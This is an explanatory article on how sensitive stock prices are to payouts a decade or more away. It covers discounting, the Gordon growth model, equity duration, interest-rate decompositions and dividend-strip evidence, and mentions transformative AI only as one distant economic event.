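# How sensitive are share prices to economic events a decade or more away?

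## What a share price is made of

A share is part-ownership of a company, with no repayment date and no promise of fixed interest. Its owner is entitled to a slice of whatever the company pays out for as long as the company lasts. Part of the share's price pays for payouts in the next few years, and part pays for payouts in the 2040s and beyond. The larger the distant part, the more the price ought to respond to events a decade or more away, such as a fall in birth rates or a new technology that spreads through the whole economy. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new reason to study this sensitivity, because researchers disagree widely about how AI will affect economic growth over the coming decades, and share prices reflect what a very large number of investors will pay for company payouts in those decades.

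### Present value and the discount rate

Money in hand can earn a return, so a payment that arrives later is worth less than the same payment now. At 8 percent a year, $46 grows to $100 in ten years. An investor who requires 8 percent will pay $46 today for $100 due in ten years, and only $10 for $100 due in thirty. The $46 and $10 are the present values of the two payments. A payment D due in t years has a present value of D / (1 + r)^t, where the discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require.

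The discount rate has two parts. One is the real interest rate, the interest on safe lending after inflation, which anyone can read from the yields of inflation-protected government bonds. The other is the equity risk premium, the additional return that investors require on shares because a company's payouts may disappoint. (For payments in ordinary dollars, which lose value to inflation, the safe rate has to include expected inflation as well. The yield on an ordinary government bond does.)

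No market quotes the equity risk premium, so analysts have to estimate it. In *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*, Damodaran (2026) forecasts the cash that US companies will pay out and finds the discount rate at which the present value of that cash equals current share prices. At the start of October 2026 that rate was 8.99 percent, made up of a ten-year government bond yield of 5.29 percent and a premium of 3.70 percent. Nine months earlier it was 8.41 percent, with a bond yield of 4.18 percent. The bond yield rose by more than a percentage point over that period, but the discount rate rose only about half as much because the premium shrank. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the accuracy of the payout forecast.

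### The constant-growth formula

The price of a share, P, is the sum of the present values of all its future payments:

P = D1/(1 + r) + D2/(1 + r)^2 + D3/(1 + r)^3 + …

A share's price depends on payments in the distant future even when investors plan to sell before then. Someone who sells in year ten receives that year's price, which the buyer pays for the payments after year ten.

To get from an endless sum to a number, suppose that payouts grow at the same rate g every year. Each term is then the term before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). Call that ratio q. If g is smaller than r, q is below one, and a series that starts at D1/(1 + r) and shrinks by the factor q each year adds up to D1/(1 + r) divided by 1 − q. Since 1 − q equals (r − g)/(1 + r), the factors of (1 + r) cancel and leave

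P = D1 / (r − g)

Textbooks call this the Gordon growth model. It fails when growth reaches or exceeds the discount rate. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) explains that the formula divides by zero when the two rates are equal and gives a negative price when growth is higher. A forecast of very fast growth must therefore include a date when the fast growth ends.

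Just short of that limit, small differences in growth make large differences in price. With a discount rate of 8 percent, a market that will pay out $2.50 next year is worth $100 if payouts grow by 5.5 percent a year for ever. If growth is instead equally likely to be 4.5 or 6.5 percent, the two possible values are $71 and $167, which average $119. As Advisor Perspectives points out, a rational investor may therefore pay more for uncertain growth than for certain growth at the same average rate.

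The first of those cases is the baseline for all the calculations that follow. It has a discount rate of 8 percent, a payout yield of 2.5 percent and payout growth of 5.5 percent. The discount rate and the growth rate both include inflation. Payout yield is one year's dividends and share buybacks divided by the market value of the shares. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares and cancels them.

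### How much of the price lies beyond year T

The formula also splits the price by date. By year T, payouts have grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T, so the claim on everything after year T will then be worth P × (1 + g)^T. Its present value is that sum divided by (1 + r)^T. As a fraction of today's price, the share of value beyond year T is therefore

s(T) = ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T

In the baseline example the ratio is 1.055/1.08, or 0.977, so the part of the price that comes from payments after year T shrinks by only 2.3 percent each time T increases by a year. About 79 percent of the price comes from payments after year 10, 63 percent from payments after year 20 and 50 percent from payments after year 30.

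Discounting alone would suggest something quite different, given that $100 due in thirty years is worth only $10. But payouts grow while they wait. The market that pays $2.50 next year pays $11.81 in year 30, and the present value of a single year's payout falls only from $2.31 in year 1 to $1.17 in year 30. (Equity duration, a common measure of how sensitive a share price is to the discount rate, rests on the same arithmetic.)

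Once the payout yield is known, the exact discount rate hardly affects how a share's value is split by date. The ratio (1 + g)/(1 + r) equals 1 − y/(1 + r), where y is the payout yield, and dividing y by 1.06 or by 1.09 gives nearly the same result. With a yield of 2.5 percent, s(10) is 78.8 percent at a discount rate of 6 percent and 79.3 percent at 9 percent. Inflation doesn't affect the ratio either, because it raises 1 + g and 1 + r in the same proportion. This is convenient because payout yields, unlike discount rates, are a matter of record. But the calculation assumes steady growth. If growth were fast for the next few years and slower afterwards, more of the value would come from early payouts at the same yield.

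### Dividends alone, or everything companies pay out

Many calculations count only dividends, not buybacks. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a dividend yield of 1.06 percent for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and a discount rate of about 8 percent. The constant-growth formula gives dividend growth of about 7 percent a year. With those numbers, s(10), the share of the price that comes from dividends more than ten years away, is about 91 percent.

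| Year T | Value beyond year T, total payouts (yield 2.5 percent) | Value beyond year T, dividends only (yield 1.06 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 percent | 91 percent |
| 20 | 63 percent | 82 percent |
| 30 | 50 percent | 74 percent |
| 50 | 31 percent | 61 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 37 percent |

Both columns can be correct for the same market because they measure payments to different owners. Dividends alone are the payments someone receives from one share by keeping it forever. Total payouts are what all companies together pay all their shareholders, including those who sell their shares back to the company.

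Suppose the baseline market consists of 1,000 shares at $100 each. In the first year the companies pay $1,060 in dividends and spend $1,440 on buybacks, which retires about 13 shares. Total payouts grow by 5.5 percent a year, but dividends per share grow by 6.9 percent because the number of shares keeps falling. After ten years 873 shares remain, each with a price of $196. That price has a present value of $91, or 91 percent of the starting price. Together the 873 shares have a present value of $79,000, or 79 percent of the market's starting value of $100,000. The two percentages differ because the companies bought back 127 shares, which would add roughly $11,500 at a present value of $91 each.

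Total payouts are the better measure for an event that affects the whole market, because the 91 percent figure takes the future path of share prices as given. If investors learned today that all payouts would stop after year ten, share prices would collapse. The same buyback budgets would then retire far more shares, and the remaining shareholders would collect larger dividends per share than the calculation assumes. Total payouts in the first ten years would not change, and they are worth 21 percent of today's price.

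Companies also issue new shares. Pruitt (2025) notes in *Dogs and Cats Living Together* that, in aggregate, the link between price and present value has to include issuance as well as buybacks. For example, the rocket company SpaceX joined the US stock market in June 2026 at a value of roughly $2 trillion. Damodaran leaves that value out of his tally of the year's gains because counting it would exaggerate what investors earned. An investor who wants to keep owning the whole market has to put in money to buy shares in each newly listed company, and that money counts as a negative payout.

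### How the baseline compares with the market

In the year to September 2025, the latest with a full set of official yields, the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.17 percent and a buyback yield of 1.79 percent, or 2.95 percent together, on a market value of $57.0 trillion (S&P Dow Jones Indices 2025). Both yields have changed since, and by September 2026 the dividend yield had fallen to 1.04 percent, the lowest in the index's history according to *Dividenden-Gau* (Fóri 2026), mainly because share prices had risen sharply.

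S&P 500 companies spent $825 billion on buybacks in the first three quarters of 2026, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to Birinyi Associates figures in 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). At that pace, the year's total would be $1.1 trillion. The index stood at 7,592 on 12 November, up 11 percent since the start of the year (Morningstar, *S&P 500 Falls 0.35% to 7592.40*, 2026), which suggests a market value of around $65 trillion. That implies a buyback yield of about 1.7 percent and a payout yield of about 2.7 percent. These estimates are rough and perhaps a little low, since Birinyi's count for 2025 is lower than the official one.

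Issuing new shares brings the payout yield back down. The United States taxes buybacks at 1 percent after subtracting the shares a company issues, so the tax that S&P Dow Jones Indices reports for the year to September 2025 implies that net buybacks were about 85 percent of the gross amount. The same proportion in 2026 would give a net payout yield close to 2.5 percent, the figure used in the baseline.

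The growth rate of 5.5 percent is harder to check, because it is assumed to last for ever and any record covers a limited period. Dividends per share rose by 5.5 percent in 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026). First Trust's *Keeping Pace with Inflation* puts their growth at 5.88 percent a year between 1979 and 2025, against inflation of 3.19 percent. But the number of shares has been shrinking, which raises both figures. Dividends and buybacks together, in dollars, grew by about 4.4 percent a year from 2018 to September 2025, a rate lowered by unusually heavy buybacks in 2018. The baseline of 5.5 percent lies between this rate and the 5.88 percent for dividends per share. The dividends-only version requires growth of 6.9 percent a year for ever, one percentage point more than the growth in dividends per share since 1979. Wachter and Wachter's inputs require even faster growth.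 They build their discount rate from an inflation-protected bond yield, so their 7 percent is growth after inflation, compared with about 2.6 percent a year for dividends per share since 1979.

The 8 percent discount rate is one percentage point below Damodaran's estimate for October 2026. That difference would matter for judging whether shares are expensive, but it has very little effect on how much of the price comes from each period, as the arithmetic above showed.

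Less of the value was distant at the end of 2018, when the payout yield was 6.01 percent. At the same discount rate, that yield puts 56 percent of the value beyond year 10. AI is now shifting some payments later. Alphabet and Meta have cut their buybacks to pay for AI investment, 金融界 reports, though banks and energy companies have more than made up the difference. Alphabet and Meta shareholders have given up cash now for a claim on later profits, and whether that was a good exchange depends on how much AI earns.

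### Transformative AI and the question of direction

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through what people can consume or through a threat to human survival. The definition covers both a world in which machines do most work and the economy grows several times faster than before, and one in which humanity loses control of its machines and dies out. It excludes AI that only makes a few companies very profitable.

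If such a technology arrived ten years from now, 79 percent of the baseline market's value would come from payouts after its arrival. That is a reason for share prices to respond to news about it today, but it doesn't determine the direction or size of the response. If investors became certain that all payouts would stop after year ten, the price would fall by 79 percent. If they became certain instead that payouts after year ten would be double what they had expected, and discounted them as before, the price would rise by 79 percent. If they expected doubled payouts but valued each of those later dollars half as much, because they expected to be much richer by then, the price would not change. A 10 percent chance of any of these outcomes would have a correspondingly smaller effect.

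It is hard to infer investors' beliefs about AI from share prices, because a share price combines what investors expect companies to pay with how much they value money at the time it arrives. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a change in the price could come from either. They therefore study government bonds, whose payments are fixed, so that only the discounting can change. With shares, one has to work out separately how transformative AI would affect payouts and the discount rate, and one effect may raise prices while the other lowers them.

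## Equity duration and what it does not measure

Duration is the standard measure of how long investors wait for their money. The economist Frederick Macaulay defined it for bonds in 1938, and analysts later extended it to shares as equity duration. It is both the average wait for a share's payments and the percentage by which the share's price falls when the discount rate rises by one percentage point. A share with a long duration is therefore very sensitive to discount rates, but it may or may not be very sensitive to an event ten or twelve years away.

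### An average wait and a price sensitivity

To find the average wait, multiply the date of each payment by the fraction of the price that comes from it, then add up the results. If half of a price comes from a payment in year 2 and half from a payment in year 10, the duration is 6 years. For a share, with PV standing for present value,

duration = [1 × PV(D1) + 2 × PV(D2) + 3 × PV(D3) + …] / P

When payouts grow at a constant rate, this sum is (1 + r)/(r − g), which is 1.08/0.025, or 43.2 years, in the baseline example. Payments after year 100 make up only 10 percent of the price but contribute 14 of the 43 years in this average.

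Because P = D1/(r − g), a small rise in r lowers the price, in percentage terms, by about 1/(r − g) times the rise. In the baseline this multiple is 1/0.025, or 40, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point lowers the price by about 4 percent. The 43.2 is larger than the 40 by a factor of 1 + r because it assumes compounding once a year; with continuous compounding the two would be equal. Most analysts use 1/(r − g), which is also the price divided by next year's payout. Counting only dividends, with Wachter and Wachter's yield of 1.06 percent, it is about 94 years.

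The two meanings agree only if the discount rate changes by the same amount for every future year. A one-point rise that lasts for ten years and then reverses lowers the baseline price by 8 percent, while a permanent one lowers it by 29 percent. The change also has to be small. A duration of 40 implies that a permanent one-point change moves the price by 40 percent in either direction, but a rise lowers it by 29 percent and a fall raises it by 67 percent. Finally, expected payouts have to stay the same when the discount rate changes, and in practice they often don't.

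A company's shares can have a duration of 40 years even if its computers and machines wear out much sooner, because shareholders own a claim on all the future replacements as well as on today's equipment (van Binsbergen 2020, *Duration-Based Stock Valuation*). Short-term debt also lengthens equity duration, because a company that issues it promises much of its early cash to lenders and leaves shareholders with the later cash.

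### Estimates from 15 years to 175

The easiest way to estimate the duration of a whole market is to take the reciprocal of its yield. Polk and Vuolteenaho (2025) do this in *Purifying the Equity Premium*, counting only dividends in the yield. By this measure, US shares had an average duration of about 55 years between 1997 and mid-2025, with a peak of 119 years around 2000. British shares averaged about 30 years from 1987 onwards.

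Single companies need another method, since many of them pay no dividends. *Implied Equity Duration* (Dechow, Sloan and Soliman, 2004) begins with a ten-year forecast of the cash a company can pay its shareholders. Each year's cash is the company's earnings minus what it keeps in order to grow, which equals its book equity (the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts) multiplied by the difference between the return on that equity and its growth rate. The forecast return on equity starts at the company's latest figure and moves towards 12 percent, closing 43 percent of the remaining gap each year. Growth starts at the company's latest sales growth and moves towards 6 percent, closing 76 percent of the remaining gap each year. Dechow and colleagues then discount the resulting cash at 12 percent.

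The ten years of cash explain part of the company's market value. Dechow and colleagues assign the rest to payments after year ten, which they assume stay level for ever. Such a stream has an average wait of 10 + 1.12/0.12, or 19.33 years, whatever the company. Its duration is then

duration = w × (average wait within the ten years) + (1 − w) × 19.33

where w is the fraction of market value that the first ten years explain.

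Alaska Air had a market value of $686 million in 1999. Its forecast cash for ten years had a present value of $440 million, or 64 percent of the market value, with an average wait of 4.8 years. The remaining 36 percent had a wait of 19.33 years, which gives the stock an overall duration of 10.0 years. Amazon, worth $8.9 billion, was losing money and growing very fast. Its forecast cash for the ten years was minus 21 percent of market value, because shareholders would first have to put more money in. Later payments had to make up the other 121 percent, so Amazon's duration was 23.0 years. Across 126,870 annual observations of US companies from 1961 to 1999, the average duration was 15.1 years.

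These figures are low mainly because the method assumes that payouts stop growing after year ten. For the baseline market, with its 8 percent discount rate, it gives a duration of 19.7 years instead of 43.2. The price and the first ten years of payouts are the same in both calculations, but a level stream delivers the remaining value sooner than a growing one. If payouts grew by 6 percent a year after year ten, Alaska Air's duration would be 13 years and Amazon's 34. Dechow and colleagues defend the level stream by arguing that long-run growth would be the same for every company and so would hardly affect how companies rank. Their method is useful for distinguishing companies with long durations from those with short ones, but not for determining the market's duration.

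In *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, Li and Wang (2023) measure duration without a forecast, by dividing the value of the whole market by the price of a claim on only the next year's dividends. In March 2000, at the peak of the technology boom, that claim was worth 0.57 percent of the market, a ratio of 175. In March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, it was worth about 2.2 percent, a ratio of 46.

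If dividends grow at a constant rate, Li and Wang's ratio equals the average wait exactly. In the baseline, next year's payout has a present value of $2.31 out of $100, so the ratio is 100/2.31, or 43.2. If growth is not constant, the ratio can be far from the average wait, because its only information about timing is the share of value that arrives in the first year. A claim that paid 0.57 percent of its value next year and everything else the year after would also have a ratio of 175, with an average wait of just under two years. The ratio better measures how highly investors value later dividends relative to next year's. Li and Wang find that forecasters predict earnings growth well for the coming year and poorly after that, and they conclude that a high ratio reflects a low discount rate more than good news about distant profits.

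| Method | What it covers | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(r − g), total payouts | Baseline example | 40 |
| 1/(r − g), dividends only | Wachter and Wachter's dividend yield | 94 |
| Price divided by dividends (Polk and Vuolteenaho) | US market, average 1997–2025 | 55 |
| Price divided by dividends (Polk and Vuolteenaho) | UK market, average 1987–2025 | 30 |
| Ten-year forecast, then level payments (Dechow and colleagues) | US companies, average 1961–1999 | 15 |
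| Price divided by price of next year's dividends (Li and Wang) | US market, March 2000 | 175 |
| Price divided by price of next year's dividends (Li and Wang) | US market, March 2009 | 46 |

### Lower payouts, longer waits

Duration has grown since the Second World War because companies pay out a smaller part of their earnings. Payouts fell from over 90 percent of earnings to less than 50 percent, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of research by Benjamin Golez and Peter Koudijs. Suppose a market's earnings are 5 percent of its price. If companies pay out everything, the payout yield is 5 percent and the duration is 20 years. If they pay out half and the price stays the same, the yield is 2.5 percent and the duration is 40 years. With a discount rate of 8 percent, the price stays the same only if the retained half raises growth from 3 to 5.5 percent. Buybacks did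 not make up for the lower dividends. Golez and Koudijs (2016) found that payouts adjusted for buybacks and new issues fell even more relative to share prices after 1945 than dividends did.

Golez and Koudijs argue in *Equity duration and predictability* (2025) that the longer duration helps explain why discount rates now account for most movements in share prices. In an earlier version (2021), they used Dutch, British and US data going back to 1629 to estimate what moves the ratio of dividends to prices. Up to 1945, changes in expected returns (that is, in discount rates) accounted for 34 percent of the variation and changes in expected dividend growth for 63 percent. After 1945, the figures were 89 and 11 percent.

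Their explanation is that changes in discount rates last longer than changes in expected growth. Suppose a change in the discount rate fades by 10 percent a year and a change in expected growth by 70 percent a year. A one-point change in either moves the price of a claim on next year's dividend by about 1 percent. But in the baseline market, a one-point change in the discount rate moves the price by about 8 percent, while the same change in expected growth moves it by only 1.4 percent.

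Much else changed around 1945, so the comparison of companies within the later period is stronger evidence. Expected returns explained 96 percent of the variation among companies with low payouts, and growth explained 9 percent. Among companies with high payouts, expected returns explained 58 percent and growth 46 percent. (The estimates need not add up to 100.) But these results describe growth news that mostly faded quickly. A permanent one-point change in growth, with the discount rate fixed, would move the price as much as a permanent one-point change in the discount rate, because r and g enter the formula only as the difference r − g.

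### Three reasons for a change in interest rates

Real interest rates in rich countries fell for decades after 1990. With a duration of 40 years, shares should have gained enormously if nothing else had changed. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, show why most of the fall did not reach share prices. They split the real interest rate into three parts:

real interest rate = pure discounting + γ × expected growth − uncertainty

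People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, so higher expected growth raises the interest rate. The number γ measures how strong this effect is. People who are uncertain about the future save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. Pure discounting covers all other influences on the rate, such as greater patience or an inflow of foreign savings.

The same three parts affect shares through the payout yield:

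payout yield = real interest rate + equity risk premium − λ × expected growth

Here λ is how many points payout growth changes when growth in the whole economy changes by one point. Combining the equations gives expected growth a weight of γ − λ in the payout yield. If γ and λ are equal, lower growth reduces the interest rate and payout growth by the same amount, and the payout yield doesn't change. Greater uncertainty lowers the interest rate but raises the equity risk premium, so those effects also tend to cancel. A fall in pure discounting has no such offset, so it lowers the payout yield one for one, and share prices rise in line with their duration.

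To measure the parts, Gormsen and Lazarus used Consensus Economics forecasts for 12 countries, with the longest series running from 1990 to 2023. In these, economists at banks and other firms predicted interest rates, inflation and economic growth five years ahead. Gormsen and Lazarus measured uncertainty by the volatility implied by stock option prices. They then estimated how real interest rates varied with growth forecasts and uncertainty, which gave a γ of about 2, and treated the variation these did not explain as pure discounting.

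Gormsen and Lazarus then compared changes across the G7 countries. The total fall in a country's real interest rate explained almost none of the variation in the change in share valuations, with an adjusted R² (the fraction of variation explained, corrected for sample size) of −0.02. The pure discounting part alone had an adjusted R² of 0.79. Seven countries are a small sample, and the pure discounting part is a remainder, so it can also contain errors. But they estimated it without using share prices, so the method did not force the fit. They report that the 2026 version gives the same result.

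In the United States, the real interest rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. Growth forecasts fell by about three quarters of a point, which together with slightly higher uncertainty explains 1.6 points of the decline. The other 0.9 points, about 35 percent of the total, were pure discounting, and only this part passed through to shares. Assuming that the whole decline passed through would overstate its effect nearly threefold. Japan's real rate fell more, by 3.3 points, but its growth forecasts had dropped so far that the rate should have fallen even further. The pure discounting part of Japan's rate therefore rose, and Japanese share valuations fell.

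The split also lets us estimate duration without forecasting payouts. Over three-year periods, US share prices fell by about 19 percent for each percentage-point rise in pure discounting, which implies a duration of 19 years. The standard error is 7.6 years, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 34 years. Gormsen and Lazarus regard 19 as a likely lower bound, because errors in measuring pure discounting push the estimate towards zero. When they used the ordinary ten-year bond yield instead, they found no significant relation to share returns. Polk and Vuolteenaho agree that simply comparing share and bond returns can't reveal duration, because risk premiums and expected dividends change at the same time as interest rates.

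### When rates fall because growth will be lower

Suppose economists lower their forecasts of long-run growth by half a percentage point and, with γ equal to 2, the real interest rate falls by one point. If the equity risk premium stays the same, the discount rate drops from 8 to 7 percent, and with unchanged payouts the price would rise from $100 to $167. But slower economic growth also slows payout growth. If λ is 2, payout growth falls twice as much as economic growth, from 5.5 to 4.5 percent, so r − g remains 2.5 percent and the price stays at $100. With the same starting duration of 40 years, the price rises to $125 if λ is 1 and falls to $83 if λ is 3.

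The available forecasts suggest a λ of 2 or a little more. Gormsen and Lazarus report that between 1998 and 2023, forecasts of US economic growth fell by 0.50 percentage points and forecasts of profit growth fell by 1.26. The ratio is 2.5, which would take the baseline price to $91.

Interest rates also tend to fall in bad times, when companies earn less. *Rate Risk and Rate Insurance* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a form of insurance, because lower rates make up for part of the loss in payouts. As a result, risk rises much less with duration for shares than for government bonds.

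Higher discount rates do not automatically offset faster growth, however. *The Response of Equity Yields to a Long-Run Shock* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, finds that after news that raises long-run growth, expected dividend growth rises while discount rates hardly change, so share prices get most of the benefit. How far interest rates respond to growth therefore has to be established case by case, including for growth from AI.

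### Shares compared with bonds of the same duration

If duration determined returns, shares and government bonds of equal duration would have gained about equally from falling interest rates, and shares would also have earned a risk premium. Van Binsbergen tested this by calculating what an investor would have earned from government bonds with the same pattern of maturities as the dividends in the S&P 500. US dividend yields of 2 to 3 percent imply a duration of 33 to 50 years. Good data exist only for bonds of up to 30 years, so he treated all later dividends as due in year 30. This lowered the calculated return on the bonds, since longer ones would have gained more.

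The bonds did at least as well as the shares from 1996 to 2020. Even a 20-year bond that pays everything at maturity returned an average of 0.86 percent a month, compared with 0.79 percent for the S&P 500, with similar volatility. From 1970 to 2020, shares earned at most about 1 percent a year more than the matched bonds. Van Binsbergen interprets this to mean that investors received little or no reward for the risk in long-term dividends. He also concludes that, other things being equal, the stock market would have lost value without the fall in interest rates. He lists a decline in expected long-run growth as a possible explanation.

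The result depends on the period. Polk and Vuolteenaho point out that a British comparison in a later version of the paper ends in December 2021, less than two months after the bond market peaked. Within four years, the longest inflation-linked British bond had lost all the excess return it had earned since the late 1980s. Using data up to mid-2025, and inflation-linked bonds instead of ordinary ones, they find that American shares earned 3.8 percent a year more than bonds of the same duration, and British shares 0.8 percent a year more.

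How well shares performed also depends on what they are compared with. Lower growth forecasts raised the prices of long-term bonds but reduced expected payouts on shares. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) therefore constructs a claim that responds only to pure discounting. US shares beat this claim by 6.1 percent a year. Investors cannot buy it, so it is less useful for measuring what they could have earned. But it helps explain how shares and bonds of equal duration could perform so differently, because expectations of the shares' payments changed while the bonds' payments were fixed.

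### Two companies with the same duration

Suppose two companies both match the baseline example, each with a price of $100 and a duration of 40 years. If the discount rate rises by a tenth of a point for all future years, both prices fall by about 4 percent, as duration predicts. Suppose instead that investors learn a new technology will wipe out one company's market and end its payouts after year 12. That company's price falls to $24.50, the present value of its first 12 payouts, while the other's stays at $100. The two companies had the same duration beforehand, and the affected company's average wait drops from 43 years to about 6 only after the news.

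Duration doesn't determine the loss from an event, even when the event's date and its effect on payouts are known. The baseline company has an average wait of 43 years. So does a claim that makes a single payment in year 43, and so does one that gets half its value from a payment in year 5 and half from one in year 81. If every payment after year 12 disappeared, the baseline company would lose 75 percent of its value, the single-payment claim 100 percent and the two-payment claim 50 percent.

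Differences in duration can also exaggerate differences in exposure to an event. At the end of 2018, when the payout yield was about 6 percent, the constant-growth formula gave the US market a duration of 17 years, less than half the baseline's 40. But if all payouts had been lost after year 10, the loss in value would have been about 70 percent as large as in the baseline.

Duration also doesn't show whether an event would raise or lower the share price, since the new technology could have increased the company's later payouts instead of ending them. It measures how sensitive the price is to changes in the discount rate. The effect of an event depends on how much of the share's value comes from payments after it, and on how the event changes those payments and the rate at which investors discount them.

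## The prices of near and far dividends

A dividend strip is a claim to the dividends of a single year, which investors can buy without buying the shares. Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2010) made the first direct measurement of strip prices in *On the Timing and Pricing of Dividends*, using the prices of options on the S&P 500. The prices of the strips for all future years add up to the value of the market, so economists can use the prices of the nearest ones to measure how much of that value comes from dividends due soon, without assuming a growth rate or a discount rate. They can also use strip prices to test the baseline example's assumption that investors require the same yearly return on a dividend due next year as on one due in forty years.

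### Two years of dividends from a pair of options

A call option on a share index is the right to buy the index on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike. A put option is the right to sell it. Someone who owns only options receives no dividends, so the difference between option prices and the index price depends on what the dividends are worth.

Suppose the index costs $100, and two-year options with a strike of $100 cost $11.96 for the call and $9.00 for the put. An investor buys the index, buys the put and sells the call, at a total cost of $97.04. If the index stands above $100 after two years, the owner of the call takes it from the investor for $100. If it stands below, the investor uses the put to sell it for $100. Either way the investor ends up with $100, and has collected two years of dividends in the meantime. At a safe interest rate of 4 percent, a certain $100 in two years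 is worth $92.46 today. The remaining $4.58 is the price of the dividends. In general,

price of the dividends = index + put − call − strike/(1 + i)^T

where i is the safe interest rate and T the number of years until the options expire. This is a rearrangement of put-call parity, the rule that two ways of buying the same payments must cost the same. It involves no forecast of dividends. (The $4.58 is also what the first two payouts of the baseline example are worth at 8 percent.)

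The method is error-prone because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. If the index price is wrong by 0.1 percent, perhaps because it was recorded a few minutes before the option prices, the price of the dividends is wrong by about 2 percent. If the true interest rate is 4.1 percent instead of 4, the error is almost 4 percent. Golez and Jackwerth (2022), in *Holding Period Effects in Dividend Strip Returns*, therefore infer the interest rate from the options themselves. They subtract the parity equation for one strike from the equation for another. The index and the dividends cancel, which leaves the rate at which option traders borrow and lend.

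### Dividend futures and the remainder

Dividend futures give the price more directly. The buyer of a future agrees today to pay a fixed sum at the end of a given year in exchange for the dividends that the index companies paid during that year. At the end of July 2007, for example, the future on the S&P 500's dividends for 2014 stood at 42.4 index points (Bansal, Miller and Yaron, 2017, *Is The Term Structure of Equity Risk Premia Upward Sloping?*). Because the buyer pays nothing until the end of the contract, the strip's price today is the futures price discounted at the safe interest rate. At 5 percent, 42.4 points due in almost seven and a half years are worth about 29.5 points now.

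Index options extend about three years ahead and dividend futures up to ten, although trading is thin at the longest maturities (van Binsbergen and Koijen 2015, *The Term Structure of Returns*). Dividend futures on the Eurostoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area, have traded on an exchange since 2008. Exchange trading of S&P 500 dividend futures began only in 2015, so researchers studying earlier years depend on price records from banks.

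Nobody trades the dividends of 2050 separately, so market prices show their value only as part of what is left after subtracting the prices of all traded strips from the index price. Gormsen and Koijen (2020), in *Coronavirus*, find that the first ten years of dividends make up about 20 percent of the value of the stock market, which leaves 80 percent for everything later. That 80 percent is a measurement, from market prices, of the dividends-only version of s(10). At the lower dividend yields of 2026, this version of s(10) is about 91 percent.

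The remainder is the combined value of the dividends from an endless series of years, so a fall in it doesn't show whether the dividends of year 15 or year 60 lost value, or whether the discount rate rose for all of them.

### Near dividends against the whole index

The return investors require on a dividend could rise or fall with its maturity. Distant dividends lose more value when fearful investors raise their discount rates, so investors may want a higher return for holding them. But recessions reduce near dividends most, because later ones have time to recover. Before strip prices were available, the leading models of share prices mostly predicted that near dividends would earn little more than safe bonds.

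Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen used S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2009 to study dividend strips with maturities of under two years. The strips had higher average returns than the index, and their prices fluctuated more. Yet their beta, the usual measure of risk, was only about 0.5, meaning that when the index rose or fell by 1 percent, the strips tended to move by about half a percent in the same direction. The difference in average returns was not statistically significant, however, because strip returns varied so much from month to month.

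Van Binsbergen and Koijen then used dividend futures to repeat the comparison in four markets, with data that start between 2002 and 2005 and end in July 2014. A future requires no upfront investment, so its return leaves out the interest on a bond of the same maturity. They therefore subtracted the return on a ten-year government bond from the index return before comparing it with the futures return. In a second comparison, they included bond returns on both sides. In the table, the gap is the average monthly return on strips of one to five years minus that on the index. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if strips really earned no more than the index.

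| Market | Gap without bond returns, points a month | p-value | Gap with bond returns, points a month | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostoxx 50 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| FTSE 100 (UK) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| S&P 500 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All four pooled | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Strips outperformed the index in every market, but the gap is significant only for the pooled portfolio and the Eurostoxx 50. The European gap is due in good part to the index's weak return, which was slightly below that of ten-year bonds over these twelve years. The relevant comparison for valuing shares includes bond returns, because discount rates include the safe interest rate. In that comparison, the American gap shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point a month.

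Returns on traded strips show no clear trend with maturity. American strips returned more the longer their maturity, from 0.41 percent a month above bonds at one year to 0.95 percent at seven. Returns on European strips fell with maturity, and the average across the four markets was roughly flat for maturities up to five years. The evidence that required returns fall with maturity comes from comparing the strips with the index. If the strips for the early years earned more than the index, later dividends must have earned less.

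Even this modest evidence was hard to reconcile with the standard models. In one of them, investors become more averse to risk as their consumption drops towards the level they are used to. Van Binsbergen and Koijen ran 1,000 simulations of that model, each covering a period as long as their data, and strips beat the index in only 1.3 percent of the simulations.

### Too many recessions

Dividend strip data cover few years, including the financial crisis of 2008. Bansal, Miller and colleagues argue in *The Term Structure of Equity Risk Premia* (2019) that the crisis distorts the averages. Europe was in recession 29 percent of the time between 2005 and 2017, compared with a long-run rate of about 20 percent. The United States was in recession 14 percent of the time, which is close to normal.

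Recessions reverse the slope of required returns, making them higher for near dividends than for distant ones. Bansal and colleagues estimate the yearly return from holding a strip until it pays by adding expected yearly dividend growth to the strip's yield, which is the current dividend relative to the strip's price, expressed per year. During American expansions, investors required −0.5 percent a year after inflation on next year's dividends and 2.0 percent on dividends five years away. During recessions, they required 6.9 percent on next year's dividends and 3.5 percent on those five years away. Europe and Japan show the same reversal.

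To estimate the long-run average, Bansal and colleagues assume that the economy is in recession 15 percent of the time. The five-year return then exceeds the one-year return by 1.7 percentage points in the United States, 0.3 in Europe and 0.2 in Japan. The 90 percent intervals all include zero, with the American one running from −0.2 to 3.3, so their conclusion that the data reject a downward slope is too strong. They do show that a dozen years of data with one deep recession can't settle the sign of the slope. Their comparison also ends at year five, and most of the market's value comes from dividends paid later.

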